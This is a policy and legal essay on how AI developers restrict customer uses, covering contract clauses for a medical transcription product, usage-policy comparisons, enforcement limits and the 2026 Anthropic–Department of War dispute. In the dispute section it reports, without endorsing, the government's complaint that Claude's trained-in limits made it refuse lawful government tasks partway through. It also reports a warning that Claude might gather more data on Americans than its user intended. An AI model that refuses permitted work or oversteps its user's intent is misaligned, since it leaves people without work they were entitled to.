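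Anthropic gave up sales to most of its customers, at least for a while, and committed up to $100 million in free usage to the selected organisations. This is evidence that a company will restrict a valuable product when it considers the danger serious. It is weaker evidence that a company would turn down a very large buyer, because many of the largest possible buyers were selected. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services also sell Anthropic's models, were launch partners. Much of the world runs on their software, which was a good safety reason to include them, so their selection doesn't show whether commercial ties mattered.

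Other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). This is a sign of pressure from buyers but thin evidence that the pressure changed any decision, because Axios does not report what the organisations offered or whether lobbying won any of them access. In June, Anthropic widened access to about 150 more organisations that met its security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), so there was also a good defensive reason to admit more organisations.

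Later that month the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Presumably it could not quickly tell which people at its approved customers were foreign nationals, since a company that vets organisations may still know very little about the people who work there. The government lifted the order after Anthropic added safeguards, as Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported.

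In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's output to customers who could not use the model directly. A security product can run the model in the background and give its user only a finished result, such as a suggested repair, so the user cannot ask for an attack program instead. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk than direct access. The developer also needs to know less about each end user, but has to check the product more carefully.

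According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations can buy Mythos 5.2, while the general public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. A medical developer could do something similar for a buyer that has not yet described its wards, by supplying transcription straight away and holding back drug ordering until the buyer describes them.

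## Writing restrictions into the contract

A reviewer's conditions on an order bind the customer only if they are in the contract. If a salesperson only asks by email that doctors check every note, the hospital's next manager may never see the request. A contract also settles in advance what the developer may do if the customer ignores a condition.

The table gives sample terms of this kind for the speech-to-text developer's contract with its integrator. A lawyer would need to adapt them to local law.

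| Part | Draft wording | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Defined use | The Integrator may use the Model to draft notes of medical consultations. It must not use the Model to recommend a diagnosis, treatment or dose, or to enter drug orders. | Separates the tasks the developer has tested from those it has not |
| 2. Conditions | A clinician who was present must check each note, and be free to change it, before anyone relies on it. The Hospital must tell the patient before recording that AI will draft the note. | Has someone who heard the conversation look for errors, and lets the patient object |
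| 3. Flow-down | The Integrator must put these terms in its contract with each Hospital and give the Developer the right to enforce them. | Carries the limits to hospitals that have no contract with the developer |
| 4. Records and reports | The Integrator must list the Hospitals and the version each one uses. It must report within two working days any error that injured a patient, or would have if staff had not caught it. | Tells the developer about faults, and whom to warn |
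| 5. Audit | Once a year, and after any injury, an independent auditor may inspect these records and a sample of notes with patients' names removed. | Tests the reports against evidence |
| 6. Suspension | If a Hospital breaks clause 1 or 2, the Developer may suspend that Hospital after ten days' notice, or at once if patients are in danger. The Integrator must keep existing notes available. | Stops the harmful use without cutting off other hospitals |
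| 7. Remedies | Whoever breaks these terms pays the reasonable cost of finding and correcting the affected notes. | Pays for repairs, and covers a loss that someone can count |

Clause 2 requires a clinician who was present, because the hospital's records show who was there. If the contract required only "appropriate human oversight", a hospital could comply by having a manager look at ten notes a year. An auditor can also check when doctors sign, since a doctor who signs forty notes in two minutes has not read them.

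Customers have good reasons to resist some of this. Audits take staff time, and a hospital may not want a software company to have any access to its records. Using an independent auditor who sees only anonymous samples addresses part of that concern. The remaining objections can be settled through price, and a developer that insists on audits may have to pay for them.

Flow-down clauses already exist in AI sales. Microsoft's cloud service offers models from another developer, Black Forest Labs. Microsoft's *Model specific terms* require a customer that builds these models into an application to bind the application's users to an enforceable agreement and an acceptable use policy. The terms also name Black Forest Labs as a third-party beneficiary, so it can enforce them even though the contract is between Microsoft and the customer.

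### Life-support clauses in chip sales

Chipmakers faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. A general-purpose chip can go into a toy or a ventilator, and the chipmaker often sells it through distributors. National Semiconductor, which Texas Instruments bought in 2011, printed a policy in its data sheets that barred customers from using its products as critical components in life-support devices without written approval from the company's president and general counsel.

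The policy defined life-support devices to include surgical implants, as well as devices that sustain life and whose failure could be expected to cause significant injury. It defined a component as critical if its failure could be expected to make the device fail or to affect the device's safety or effectiveness. So a chip that controlled a ventilator's air pressure needed approval, but one that lit up the maker's logo did not. Texas Instruments had a similar rule that required officers of both companies to sign an agreement specifically covering the use.

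AI developers could copy this way of defining a forbidden use by what happens when the component fails. A hospital could then use speech software for appointment letters but not for drug doses. Requiring approval from the top of the company also keeps the decision away from sales staff.

But a ventilator maker can order chips from a distributor's catalogue without reading the data sheet, and the chipmaker may never find out. The clause then helps the chipmaker mostly in court, if at all. DuPont's similar statement about its plastics did not stop hundreds of patients from suing it.

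### What AI developers' policies require

AI developers usually put their restrictions in an acceptable use policy, which the contract requires the customer to follow. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct kinds of prohibited use. Anthropic's policy prohibited 69 of them, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, prohibited 14.

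Only eight policies explicitly mentioned medical advice, compared with 26 that mentioned misinformation. More policies probably covered medicine, because Klyman counted a restriction only where the wording was nearly identical, so a broad ban on harmful uses would not have counted. He worried that differences among the policies could fragment the supply chain. An integrator that uses three developers' models in one product must satisfy three sets of rules, which may define the same forbidden use differently.

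Those policies have since been replaced, and some of the rules are now much more specific. The current ones are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* and Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025). Mistral has since revised its policy without changing its scope. OpenAI's took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's dates from 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms.

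| Developer | Medical use | Other safety-critical use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person must review advice and decisions about an individual, who must be told that AI was involved | A qualified person must be able to watch and stop dangerous equipment, and a separate controller must enforce its safety limits |
| OpenAI | Tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence need "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional | No automated high-stakes actions without human review, including those involving product safety components |
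| Google (Gemini API) | No clinical practice, medical advice, or use that a medical device regulator oversees | No safety-critical work with its robotics models |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No unlicensed practice of medicine | No operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology or heavy machinery |
| Mistral (its own platform) | No diagnoses, treatment suggestions or health guidance "without proper qualification" | No content related to operating energy, transport or water infrastructure |

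Google's rule is the strictest and the easiest to understand. It would probably rule out the speech integrator's note-taking product even if a doctor checked every note, because writing up a consultation is part of clinical practice. But these terms do not cover Google's main cloud platform, so whether the ban applies depends on how the customer buys the model. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which applies to the products that refer to it, is less strict. It requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm a person's rights in areas such as healthcare.

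A flat ban also leaves doubt about borderline uses. A clinic's receptionist who uses the model to reschedule an appointment is working in a clinic but is not practising medicine. In 2023, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* removed much of this doubt for customers by stating that the ban on clinical purposes did not restrict scheduling and other administrative tasks.

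Anthropic's extra requirements apply to advice about an individual patient. They don't cover explaining how a treatment works, or drafting and summarising that is not itself the final recommendation, so the integrator could produce notes without meeting them. If it added a feature that interpreted a patient's symptoms, a qualified person with the authority to change the result would have to review it before anyone gave it to the patient as advice or acted on it.

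This rule is wider than the previous one. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of 2025 applied the high-risk requirements only to outputs for consumers, not to dealings between businesses, so they apparently would not have covered a diagnostic tool sold to hospitals for their doctors. The current rules apply to anyone who uses the model for such recommendations.

Anthropic lets insurers skip human review when a decision is wholly favourable, such as approving care that a clinician has ordered, but still requires it for refusals. That seems a sensible use of reviewers' time, because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment.

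Anthropic's conditions for machines resemble engineering requirements. If a model adjusts an infusion pump, the pump or a separate controller must enforce the maximum dose, so that the model is not the only safeguard against an overdose. The pump must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. An engineer can test both conditions by requesting too high a dose and cutting the connection.

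OpenAI's phrase "appropriate involvement" is much harder to test. It could mean that a doctor reads every answer, or that a doctor approved the product's instructions last year. OpenAI adds narrower terms for particular products. ConductAtlas reports that the terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare prohibit specific diagnostic functions and require independent professional judgement.

Meta and Mistral mainly regulate who gives the advice. A licensed doctor who relied on an untested model to calculate children's doses would arguably comply with both companies' medical rules. Professional qualifications matter, but they don't show that the model is accurate enough.

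Several developers also allow exceptions. OpenAI can approve an otherwise prohibited use for one partner, on stated conditions, much as the chipmakers did. Anthropic can tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The US military, however, has pressed for terms that permit all lawful uses.

### Mistral's policy and customers' own computers

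Mistral's policy does not apply to products that run on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or to Mistral's open models. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) found this scope unchanged on 8 September 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* showed no newer version by 21 October.

A hospital that runs a Mistral model on its own servers is therefore outside the policy's medical rule, but it still has a contract with Mistral. Under the terms for customers' own infrastructure, Mistral can audit a customer, including its premises and computers, once a year with ten business days' notice (Mistral AI, 2026). If the auditors find unauthorised use, Mistral can charge extra fees or order the customer to destroy unauthorised copies. Some customers must also report their usage each quarter, counted in seats, pages or nodes.

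These powers mostly protect Mistral's revenue and its model. Mistral can't learn from a count of seats whether nurses are using the model to set doses. But an auditor already on site could easily check whether clinicians sign their notes, if the contract required signatures. Adding a clinical condition to an existing audit would cost far less than setting up a new audit.

Other parts of Mistral's contracts restore the usage policy, but inconsistently. Customers who run its audio-generating products on their own computers must follow the policy. That requirement would cover a product that reads test results aloud in a cloned voice but apparently not one that turns speech into text. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which apply to customers who buy through cloud providers and resellers, forbid uses that violate "any of our policies". A customer could reply that it cannot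 violate a policy that does not apply to it, and would probably have the stronger argument.

Anthropic avoids this confusion by applying its policy to people who reach its models through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to users of products built on those models. A developer that sells through several channels is safer with one set of conditions on medical use for all of them than with a separate document for each, because a customer can switch channels without changing what it does with the model.

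### What a contract cannot do

A contract generally binds only those who agree to it, so a hospital that never accepted the developer's terms cannot break them. A flow-down clause requires each reseller to include the terms in its own sales contract, but later buyers are not bound if one reseller leaves them out. If each of three resellers has a 90% chance of passing the terms on, the last customer receives them about 73% of the time (0.9³). Making the developer a third-party beneficiary lets it enforce a reseller's agreement with a customer, but only if the reseller made one.

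A seller also can't tell from a contract when someone breaks it. Integrators once had to register their applications with OpenAI, which for a time also reviewed them before launch. In November 2022, OpenAI dropped registration and began to rely on automated and manual monitoring. This was quicker for customers, but OpenAI no longer had a list of what they were building. It still requires approval for services that pass on direct access to its models, but not when an integrator builds a model into its own product.

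Even a customer who wants to comply may read the rules late. In *API usage policy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the maker of an app that played an "expert longevity doctor" asked whether a professional had to review its messages. The app was already in use and becoming popular, and the policy at the time prohibited tailored medical advice without such review. In other cases, the seller learns of a possible breach from outsiders. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 after journalists reported how the unit used them.

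Suing for damages rarely helps either. Courts normally compensate the developer only for its own loss, but most of the harm falls on someone else. Suppose a hospital breaks clause 1 by using the speech product for drug orders, and a patient suffers an injury that costs $500,000. The developer may lose only a few days of its engineers' time. The developer could write a fixed penalty into the contract, but courts in England and the United States can refuse to enforce a disproportionate one.

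An indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages, is more useful if the patient sues the developer. Mistral's terms for partner sales require one from customers who break the rules and don't cap the customer's liability for such breaches. But an indemnity is worth no more than the assets of the company that gives it, and the law limits how far companies can use contracts to avoid liability for injuries.

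Suspension is usually the most practical remedy. Under its partner terms, Mistral can suspend a customer even without a breach if continued use could harm anyone. Suspension takes effect immediately for a hosted model, but for a delivered copy it works only if the customer stops using the model. If the contract ends, the customer must destroy its copies and certify within seven days that it has done so. Mistral watermarks the copies it delivers so that it can trace them, but it says the watermark gives it no access to them, so it has to trust the certificate or send an auditor.

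### Whether AI terms of use would hold up in court

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that many AI terms of use may be unenforceable under American law, because the developer may not own what it claims to license. A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe copyright. American copyright protects human authorship, but a model's parameters come from automated training and its answers come from the model. If copyright covers neither, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy them.

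The developer can still sue for breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley expect difficulties there too. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. For that reason, a federal appeals court in 2022 rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken its terms of service by copying its transcriptions of songs. A developer that sues someone for copying a model's answers could lose on the same ground. Henderson and Lemley think laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks offer limited help. They pointed out that developers had suspended accounts but had not gone to court for damages or an injunction over such terms.

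Henderson and Lemley don't regard this as entirely bad, because restrictive terms can discourage honest safety research and keep competitors out. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful. Klyman also warns that strict enforcement can hinder researchers.

The argument is weaker for a medical contract than for a website's terms. A promise that a clinician will check each note has little to do with copying, so it is less likely to clash with copyright law than a ban on training a rival model. Henderson and Lemley themselves expect rules against harmful use to fare better than rules against competition. A hospital that has negotiated and signed a contract also can't easily claim it never agreed. A developer that hosts its model can close an account without owning any copyright, because it controls the computers.

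Terms can also benefit a developer that never sues anyone. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* see OpenAI's restriction on licensed advice as a way to shift responsibility to users. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's reading of the 2025 version, makes a similar point and adds that the tools would still answer medical questions. Such a clause may therefore protect the developer in court without helping patients.

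Henderson and Lemley are right that a policy posted on a website offers little protection, and regulators shouldn't count it as a safeguard merely because it exists. When the seller has a signed contract with a known hospital, the larger obstacles are that it may not find out about a breach and may not be willing to lose the customer.

### Open-weight licences

A developer that releases open weights has no accounts to close and no list of users, so it relies on a licence that accompanies the files. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow Meta's acceptable use policy and to keep a notice naming the licence in every copy they pass on. If someone deletes the notice and shares the files, people who download that copy may never have agreed to any terms. Meta would then need a copyright claim against them, and Henderson and Lemley's argument is strongest there.

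These licences spread widely. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, used Meta's earlier Llama 2 licence. Reuse saves integrators from studying new terms for each model, but it copies any weakness in the terms. If the standard licence forbids only unlicensed medical practice, thousands of adapted models come with the same narrow rule.

An open-weight licence mainly restrains organisations that have lawyers and a reputation to lose. These include most hospitals and their suppliers, so the restriction is worth writing, but it does little against someone who means harm. Mistral chose not to apply its usage policy to its open models, which is realistic about enforcement but gives up a chance to warn careful users. Developers can give that warning in the model's documentation instead, by listing the medical tasks they have not tested.

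### What developers disclose about enforcement

Outsiders can easily read the rules but seldom learn what happens to customers who break them. Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. He also noted that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies but not to enforce them, whereas China's 2023 rules require providers to act against illegal use, for example by suspending the service.

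The companies publish some general information about enforcement. Google says on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page that automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse. Anthropic lists its possible responses, from a warning to closing the account, and OpenAI lets customers appeal. Mistral's wording has become vaguer. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* of June 2026, that month the company replaced a promise to investigate reports promptly with one to take necessary measures "as soon as possible".

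The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large AI developers on how much they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, gave developers credit for explaining how they enforce their usage policies, telling users why they have been penalised, and offering an appeal. In the 2025 edition the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies. The use of models after release and the effects of that use were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index measures only disclosure, so a developer could score well by describing a process it hardly ever uses.

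For medical use, hospitals and regulators would learn much more from a few yearly totals: how many medical customers the developer investigated, how it learned of each problem, how many customers it suspended, and how many it restored after an appeal. Developers have a fair reason to keep their detection methods secret, since people could use the details to avoid detection, but that reason doesn't apply to the totals.

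## When a very large customer rejects the limits

Threatening to suspend a customer works only if the customer wants to keep the product. In early 2026 the US Department of War decided it would rather lose Anthropic's models than accept two restrictions on their use. It then tried to stop other organisations from dealing with the company.

### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklisting

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms for military users always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Such warfare could involve Claude picking out a target, deciding that it meets the conditions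 for attack and launching the strike, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes.

In autumn 2025 the Department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and to let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

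Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary Emil Michael exchanged drafts by email from December to early March. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons and surveillance, and newspapers reported on the talks. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, the Department would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is a necessity.

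Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months.

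Hegseth's formal designations, dated 3 March and made under two statutes, were narrower than his announcement. Government lawyers later told the California court that the designation before it left contractors free to use Claude in work for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system. Negotiations had continued, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

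Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if they stood in full, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Department-related customers by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had a reason to make the harm look large, and its estimate assumed that it could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors. But some damage was already visible. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries about the designation, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the FDA.

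### The Department's case

An army cannot pause an operation to ask a supplier for permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a commander with minutes to act, having to call looks like a veto. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

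Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation while talking to a software vendor that supports the Department. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it. The D.C. Circuit majority still thought the episode had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

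The bans also need interpretation. A ship's gun that automatically shoots at incoming missiles is autonomous, but whether using it counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" may depend on whether it could also hit a piloted aircraft. An accountable public body has a better claim to decide such cases than a vendor does. Tech Policy Press calls Anthropic's position "reverse regulation" because a private firm was setting rules for a public institution. It accepts that use restrictions are generally legal and common, but objects to companies using them to settle fundamental questions of privacy and national security.

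The Department's other main argument was about reliability. Anthropic trains some of its limits into the model, so the model could refuse partway through a task even if the contract permits that task. The majority judges noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that they took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Testing might not find every such refusal. Government lawyers argued in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). A buyer that cannot evaluate a model has to rely partly on the vendor's intentions.

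This argument could also justify more than cancelling the Department's own contract. Contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so the Department could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on its model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks a supplier of critical AI creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and filed a brief supporting the Department.

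The reliability argument has two weaknesses. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, so opacity alone is not a reason to single out Anthropic. The only refused requests that the California court discusses in detail came from the CDC and went to the ordinary commercial model, not the military version.

### Anthropic's case

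Anthropic argued that it knew better than its customer how its models fail. In an email of 15 January, Amodei said the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess the Department's conduct of operations. Anthropic did not believe Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. An engine maker might similarly refuse to certify its engine above a certain temperature, because the heat the metal can withstand doesn't depend on who has authority over the aircraft.

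On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Government agencies can lawfully buy some personal data from commercial brokers, including records of people's movements. When analysts had to read these records themselves, an agency could follow only a limited number of people. A model that can combine millions of records removes much of that limit with no change in the law. A contract that permits every lawful use would then permit surveillance that legislators never considered. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

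The company was willing to lose the customer, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The two bans had been in force for as long as the military had used Claude, and the Department had not previously treated them as a security risk.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's supporters could reply that the bans wouldn't stop the Department from doing anything it wants to do. The Department could answer that banning something already illegal only makes a company a second judge of what the law means.

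Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons is the stronger of its two. It rests mainly on a claim about performance, which the Department could test and which might not hold for a better model. The surveillance ban is harder to defend on performance grounds, because Claude may well be good at combining records. It depends on a judgement about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. Anthropic partly acknowledged this when it told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company is entitled to act on its values, but the Department is free to look for a supplier that doesn't share them.

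### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. It challenged the first designation, made under section 3252 of Title 10, in a federal trial court in California. The second was made under section 4713 of Title 41, which Congress passed in 2018. Challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Both laws were meant to protect government technology from tampering, and Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers.

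| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who has to pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage the system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Other measures under review | The president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
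| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the Department, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress had passed that law out of concern about attacks on military systems, and the Department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A company that openly states its terms does not fit easily on that list. Lin also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers by ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, and that the government should have heard the company before acting. The record did not show which less intrusive measures the Department had considered, although the law requires the secretary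 to find that none was reasonably available.

The 2018 law has broader wording. It applies to "any person", so the risk can come from an American supplier. Its term "manipulate" is more neutral than "subvert", and could cover a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under this law. The judges did not have to decide whether the Department had struck the best balance, and wrote that this was for the president and the secretary of war (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

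Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the statute covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain* (2026). Because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, she did not decide whether it also violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She had told the lawyers in May that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by the company, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

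Each side has a good textual argument. In section 4713, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions and extracting data. Readers usually take a general word at the end of such a list to mean something similar to the rest, which favours Henderson. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "an adversary" in the earlier law, which suggests it wanted a broader power. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when statements in Congress pointed to different threats.

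The courts disagreed about motive, and the wording of the statutes does not explain why, since both applied a similar test, asking whether Anthropic's public statements had caused the government to act against it. Lin pointed out that the bans had been in place for two years, that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public, and that the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. Michael had also complained, in his memo recommending the designation, that Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit majority drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, that the Department kept negotiating even after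 Amodei's essay in January, and that it acted only once the company had finally refused the term.

The dates cannot settle the question, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and the final refusal. Michael's memo supports Lin, since it lists the company's publicity among the reasons for distrust. Lin was also reviewing harsher measures than the exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld. A contractor that uses Claude to write its marketing copy poses no obvious danger to a weapons system, so an order to stop using it looks more like punishment than protection. The exclusion the D.C. Circuit upheld covered the Department's own systems and its contractors' work on them, where the reliability argument is much stronger.

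The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make vendors less open. A buyer can plan around an announced limit, for instance by using another model for that task. If announcing a limit helps the government label the vendor a risk, vendors have a reason to drop their limits or describe them vaguely. CCIA, a technology trade group, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

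The D.C. Circuit's decision did not cancel Lin's judgment, which concerned a different designation and other orders. The Department could therefore exclude Claude from its supply chain, but Lin's ruling still blocked the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that the executive branch had won.

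### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Department broke with Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published permits "all lawful purposes" and then refers to particular laws and policies. It forbids using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Department's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out a review process, but it does not ban the weapons. The clause may therefore allow an autonomous weapon that Anthropic's ban would have ruled out.

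OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed, so the Department could not loosen the limits later by rewriting its own directive. This helps protect a developer that accepts a lawful-use term, because otherwise a customer that writes some of its own rules could change the contract without asking the developer.

The surveillance language ended up closer to what Anthropic had wanted. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Department added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The word "intentional" still leaves room for an agency to collect data about Americans while investigating foreigners. But the Department accepted this term from OpenAI, so its dispute with Anthropic was probably about more than the substance of the surveillance ban.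 Tone, trust and who interprets the limits may have mattered as much.

Several large developers had relaxed their military policies before Hegseth's instruction.

| Company | Earlier position | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses | Removed that wording in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons |
| Meta | Its licence terms banned military uses of its Llama models | Made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024 |
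| Google | It pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Dropped the pledge in February 2025 |

Google had made its pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When Google withdrew the pledge, it argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it no longer names any weapon or form of surveillance that it will refuse to build. Because these promises are less specific than the old pledge, an employee or customer can hardly show that Google has broken them.

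### What the episode shows about commercial pressure

Money may explain why all these companies gave way, since defence work was growing and each new policy let the company take on more of it. Executives may also have changed their minds about military AI, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and policy documents cannot show which reason mattered more. The January 2026 instruction came too late to cause the changes companies made in 2024 and 2025, but it made a lawful-use term the standard condition for selling AI to the Department.

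Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can keep a limit when a great deal of money is at stake, though Anthropic first agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. The refusal may have brought benefits as well as losses, because a public stand can attract customers and staff who share the company's views.

For the next supplier, the threat of punishment may matter more than the contract. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth at most $200 million. If refusing a term carries a 10% chance of losing $2 billion in other business, the average loss from punishment is also $200 million. A supplier might therefore accept the term even if it could easily afford to lose the contract. Courts can reduce this pressure by striking down unlawful penalties, but Anthropic waited six months for its judgment in California, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in the meantime.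 The D.C. Circuit weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supplies during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### How a hospital chain differs

Suppose a hospital chain that provides 40% of the speech-to-text developer's profit demands a term permitting "all lawful uses". The chain can threaten to leave, ask for a lower price or complain to other hospitals. It may also be able to require its own software suppliers to avoid the developer's model, though competition law may limit this. The chain cannot declare the developer a national security risk, order unrelated companies to stop dealing with it or compel it to supply the product. A judge would also defer far less to the chain's view of its own needs than to a defence secretary's view in wartime. The developer's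 likely loss from refusing is therefore the chain's business and some reputation.

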